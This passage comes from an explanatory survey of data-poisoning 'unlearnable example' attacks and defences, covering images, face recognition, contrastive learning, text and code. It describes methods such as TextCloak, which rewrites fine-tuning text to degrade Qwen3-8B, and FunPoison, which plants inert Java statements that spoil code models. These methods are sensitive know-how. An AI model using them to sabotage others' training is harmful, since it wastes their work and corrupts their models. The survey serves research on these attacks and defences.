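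CUDA, a 2023 attack, applies a slightly different filter to the images of each class. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, six general defences left a ResNet-18 with at most 49.32% accuracy. COIN, a 2025 defence designed for this kind of noise, raised it to 72.02%. Pictures already published with CUDA therefore lost much of their protection.

Owners can adapt too, but this can only help protect new pictures. Dang and colleagues argue, without testing it, that making noise immune to one operation gains an owner little against GAA, since its search would shift to operations that still work. *BridgePure* (2024) reports that limited leakage can also be enough to break a protection whose workings are secret. A public app that adds the noise could cause such a leak, because scrapers could submit their own photos and compare them with the results.

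The trainer has to find out which defence works, but a small set of clean, labelled images is enough to do this. With 400 images, the measured accuracy is usually within about five points of the true value, so it is easy to tell a method that reaches 80% from one that reaches 30%.

A data owner needs to consider the highest accuracy that any defence can achieve, including future ones. On CIFAR-10, the best defences now reach about 91% or more against the original error-minimizing noise and at least 68% against DUNE. Perturbing photos can still deter a careless scraper or make training more expensive, but someone who needs to prevent models from learning a face for decades should not publish the photo.

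A saboteur needs the poison to work only once. A victim who discovers it and still has the images can purify them and train again, but has already lost the time and money spent on the failed run. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) distinguishes trainers who know nothing of the attack from those who suspect one and those who know the method. A saboteur can hope for the first kind, but even that trainer could unknowingly defeat many attacks by routinely saving images as low-quality JPEGs.

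## Do the attacks work beyond labelled image collections?

In most of the experiments described so far, a network learns to predict one label per picture, so noise that predicts the label is enough to ruin training. Such noise gives the attacker less of an advantage when the network learns without labels, compares faces instead of naming them, or learns from text.

### Training without labels

Noise that predicts labels does little harm in contrastive learning, which trains a feature extractor to match two randomly altered views of each picture. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) trained extractors on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a common contrastive method, and then trained a last layer on the frozen features. Accuracy was 91.8% with clean images, 91.3% with error-minimizing noise and 81.5% with adversarial poisoning.

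Their own attack, Contrastive Poisoning, applies the idea of error-minimizing noise to the contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\; x_1+\delta_1,\,\dots,\,x_B+\delta_B\big)$$

The loss covers a whole batch of $B$ pictures because it compares them with one another. The attacker alternates between training the extractor $f_\theta$ and adjusting the noise, and computes the noise's gradient through the random crops and colour changes so that the noise still works after them. Two other contrastive methods, MoCo and BYOL, compare one view's features with those from a second, slowly updated copy of the extractor. Normal training sends no gradient through that copy. When the attacker sent gradients through it while crafting the noise, the victims' accuracy fell by a further 7 to 20 points.

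The two views share the noise as well as the object. After training, the extractor produced almost identical features for two views of a poisoned picture, but often very different features for two views of a clean one. Accuracy fell severely, to 44.9% with SimCLR, 55.1% with MoCo and 56.9% with BYOL, though all three extractors still learned a good deal.

The attack also depends on guessing the victim's training method. With sample-wise noise made for SimCLR, BYOL still reached 85.4% accuracy. Class-wise noise transferred better, holding accuracy to between 57% and 68% for every pairing of methods and reducing ordinary supervised training to about 10%, but the attacker needs labels to make it. A SimCLR victim also raised accuracy from 68.9% to 90.3% by adding random noise to the pictures.

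Mixing in clean data helps the victim less than it does in supervised training. When He and colleagues added sample-wise noise to 80% of the pictures, accuracy was 72.2%. Training on only the clean 20% gave 78.6%, so a victim would have done better to delete the poisoned pictures. With half the pictures poisoned, the difference was only 1.5 points.

### One poison for both kinds of training

A data owner can't know whether a scraper will use labels, so Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) judged attacks in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* by the victim's best result across six training methods. Four use no labels, and the other two are ordinary supervised training and supervised contrastive learning, which gives similar features to pictures with the same label. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. T-AAP is a competing attack from 2024 that crafts adversarial poisoning under stronger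 augmentation.

| Poison | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | Four methods without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59% | 94.75% | 91–92% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.47% | 89.04% | 89% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.94% | 60.62% | 75–77% |
| Contrastive Poisoning, sample-wise, made for SimCLR | 93.80% | 94.21% | 39–87% |
| TUE | 29.37% | 84.22% | 47–88% |
| T-AAP | 10.44% | 25.19% | 43–49% |
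| Transferable Poisoning | 37.34% | 41.72% | 16–39% |

Liu and colleagues propose Transferable Poisoning, an attack that alternates between lowering the supervised loss and lowering a general contrastive loss, using one shared network for both. Sharing the network matters, because when they made the two kinds of noise separately and added them at half strength, supervised contrastive learning still reached 92% accuracy.

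The victim's best result was 41.72% under Transferable Poisoning and 48.61% under T-AAP. The gap was much wider on TinyImageNet, at 4.57% against 27.95%. But on CIFAR-10, Transferable Poisoning damaged ordinary supervised training less than error-minimizing noise and T-AAP did. Like most earlier attacks, it also lost much of its effect once part of the data was clean.

Missing labels seem to be only part of the reason older noise fails. In the table, supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels, still reached 89% accuracy on images with error-minimizing noise. Contrastive methods alter colours heavily and often turn pictures grey, and the earlier greyscale results showed that this removes much of the noise. Crafting noise to withstand stronger alterations also seems to help the attacker, since T-AAP did far better than ordinary adversarial poisoning against supervised contrastive learning.

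### Protecting a few faces

Someone who perturbs all their own photos can get more protection than most of the mixing results suggest, because the network has no clean example of that person. In the face-recognition test described earlier, accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% without protection to 16% with error-minimizing noise and 8% with adversarial poisoning. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace, a collection of celebrity photos, using noise crafted with photos of 100 people from another collection. Fowl and colleagues crafted their noise on a network already trained on WebFace, so the two figures do not compare the methods on equal terms.

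Both tests used a recogniser that picks from a fixed list of names, whereas large systems usually compare the features of a new photo with stored ones. When Huang and colleagues tested whether their network could tell if two photos showed the same person, it still did well on the 50 protected people, because it had learned good features from the other faces. It failed only when they perturbed the entire training set, which a few people could not do to a company's data. Its score then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

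Fawkes and LowKey try to give the stored photos misleading features. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* tested them on photos of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the protected person. The recogniser matched each new photo to the stored photo with the most similar features. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only for the feature extractor it had been designed to work against. An update raised the error rate to 100% for one newer extractor but failed against another, MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against CLIP, a general image model that the researchers had tuned on faces.

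The paper's main objection is that a company can run a better recogniser on old photos, whose noise can no longer change. The Fawkes update had completely fooled one extractor, but the error rate on that extractor was 6% when half of a person's photos carried the old noise and half the new. A single unperturbed photo also greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have unperturbed photos online.

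The face tests are weaker evidence about *later* recognisers than they seem, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. These failures show that the tools have trouble with unfamiliar recognisers, whatever their age. A separate ImageNet experiment gives more direct evidence about later networks. Perturbations made against four networks from 2015 or earlier fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

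A company can also defeat the protection without waiting. The researchers ran the public tools on other people's photos and trained an extractor to give the clean and perturbed versions similar features. The tools had caused error rates of 55–77% before this training, but afterwards protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The photos were neatly cropped and only one person at a time used protection, which may have made the company's task easier. But the tests counted only the top match, a stricter standard than police might use, since they might look through the first 50.

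### Why text is different

Nobody will notice if a pixel's value changes from 120 to 121. Text can't be changed by such small amounts because words are discrete, and replacing one word can change what a sentence means.

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, adapted error-minimizing noise by searching for word swaps. Language networks represent each word $w$ as a list of numbers $e_w$, called an embedding. The attacker cannot move a word gradually, but can use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if another word $s$ took its place:

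$$\Delta L \approx (e_s - e_w)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_w} L$$

The search ranks every possible word swap in a text and makes only the one that should lower the loss most. On news articles sorted into four subjects, the swaps made with an untrained network were the most effective, and they followed a very simple pattern. Five words accounted for at least 91% of the swaps in each subject, and no replacement word appeared in more than one subject, so the replacement words served as hints to the label.

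People can therefore insert such hints by hand instead of running the computationally intensive search. The paper reports that handmade hints also work on pretrained language models, and when only some users add them. But each hint has to point to a label from a fixed list, and someone who fine-tunes a chatbot usually wants it to write open-ended answers.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, address that case by training one language model to rewrite text so that it harms another. Each round works like this:

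1. The rewriting model produces four versions of a small batch of questions, leaving the answers alone.
2. For each version, a fresh copy of a surrogate model takes one fine-tuning step on the rewritten batch.
3. The program measures the surrogate's loss on a few clean questions.
4. The rewriting model gets a higher reward for a higher loss, and a penalty if the text has lost its meaning or sounds unnatural.

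Like DeepConfuse, this method looks one update ahead. In one example, the rewriting model added the phrase "After locating the other endpoint" to a geometry problem. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on up to 1,200 rewritten examples from each of six datasets. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on clean test questions.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned on rewritten text |
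|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

Older methods for text lowered the average by less than 3 points. But the first two datasets account for three quarters of TextCloak's total effect. On MATH, RACE and MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning on the rewritten text still improved the model, so the text was not unlearnable.

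Mixing in clean text did little to protect the model. With only 20% of the training text rewritten and the rest clean text from a similar dataset, its score on ARC-Challenge still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. Mixing in clean data does help with labelled images, and nobody has clearly explained the difference.

The rewritten text may partly disrupt how the model gives its answers, more than what it knows. GPT-OSS-20B, another model in the tests, scored 21.6% on ARC-Challenge before any fine-tuning. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the scoring depends heavily on the form of the answer. A control also suggests that the measurements are fragile, because adding five random tokens (words or word fragments) to each MMLU-Pro question lowered a larger Qwen model's score from 55.6% to 12.3%, more damage than TextCloak did. TextCloak was also less effective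 when the victim updated all the weights instead of a small added set.

Less is known about models that take both pictures and text. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) says that research on unlearnable examples for these models is limited, and suggests that their size and extensive training may make them harder to poison.

### Code that works but teaches badly

Attacks on program code face an extra constraint, since one wrong character can stop a program from running. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FunPoison, an attack that leaves the behaviour of Java programs unchanged. It collects single statements from real code, repairs them until they compile, and discards any that could affect the rest of a program. It then inserts a few into functions, where they run but achieve nothing. An inserted fragment might create an object and retrieve its identification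 number, so that automatic tools do not remove the fragment as unused.

To check that the code stays usable, Xiao and colleagues poisoned 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The library still passed all 57,764 of its tests.

To test the attack, the researchers fine-tuned several code models on 100,000 Java functions, 10% of them poisoned. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at the first attempt in HumanEval-X and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with automatic tests.

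| Model | Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval-X | 31% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | MBPP | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| CodeLlama-7B | HumanEval-X | 29% | 31% | 23% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | HumanEval-X | 30% | 38% | 30% |

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made three of the four results worse than not fine-tuning, and the fourth showed no gain. A victim who tests the model will notice this and can go back to the original model. That is enough for a data owner who wants to deter unauthorised training.

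A small share of poison can do this because the model learns to write the fragments along with the rest of the code, whereas in an image classifier the noise is only in the input. If the DeepSeek model had spoiled just a tenth of its answers, its score on HumanEval-X would have fallen from 38% to about 34%, so it must have spoiled far more than a tenth. In 820 programs it wrote after training on the poisoned data, Xiao and colleagues counted 435 of the do-nothing statements, 415 of them in programs that failed. These programs probably failed in part because many fragments use a small class defined elsewhere in the poisoned file, and a program that includes the fragment without the class will not compile.

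The harm also depends on where the fragments are placed. When Xiao and colleagues put the same fragments inside branches that never run, the model scored 38%, the same as with clean data. They conclude that fragments do harm only on the path a program follows when it runs. But the model never runs the code during training. A branch with an impossible condition is easy to recognise, so the model may have learned to separate its contents from the real solution.

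The poison was hard to remove. It is unclear which of four cleaning methods limited the damage best. DeCoMa, one of the stronger filters, caught 54% of the poisoned functions but also discarded 43% of the clean ones. Models fine-tuned on the remaining functions still did worse than before fine-tuning. Reformatting the code did not help either. The tests covered only fine-tuning on Java code, so the effect on a model trained from scratch on a much larger collection is unknown.

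### Has any deployed model failed to learn?

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained the victim model themselves. There seems to be no public evidence that a company's deployed model has failed to learn from protected data.

Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, which shows demand for protection but not whether the tool worked. Users normally can't see the model that a company trains on their photos. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the company's system twice, with and without the perturbations, and test both versions on clean photos.

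Real collections also differ from most of the test sets. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that protected data often end up mixed with clean data, and most image attacks lose their effect on such mixtures. Untested protection can also do harm. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* warns that some people may trust the tool and post photos they would otherwise have kept offline.
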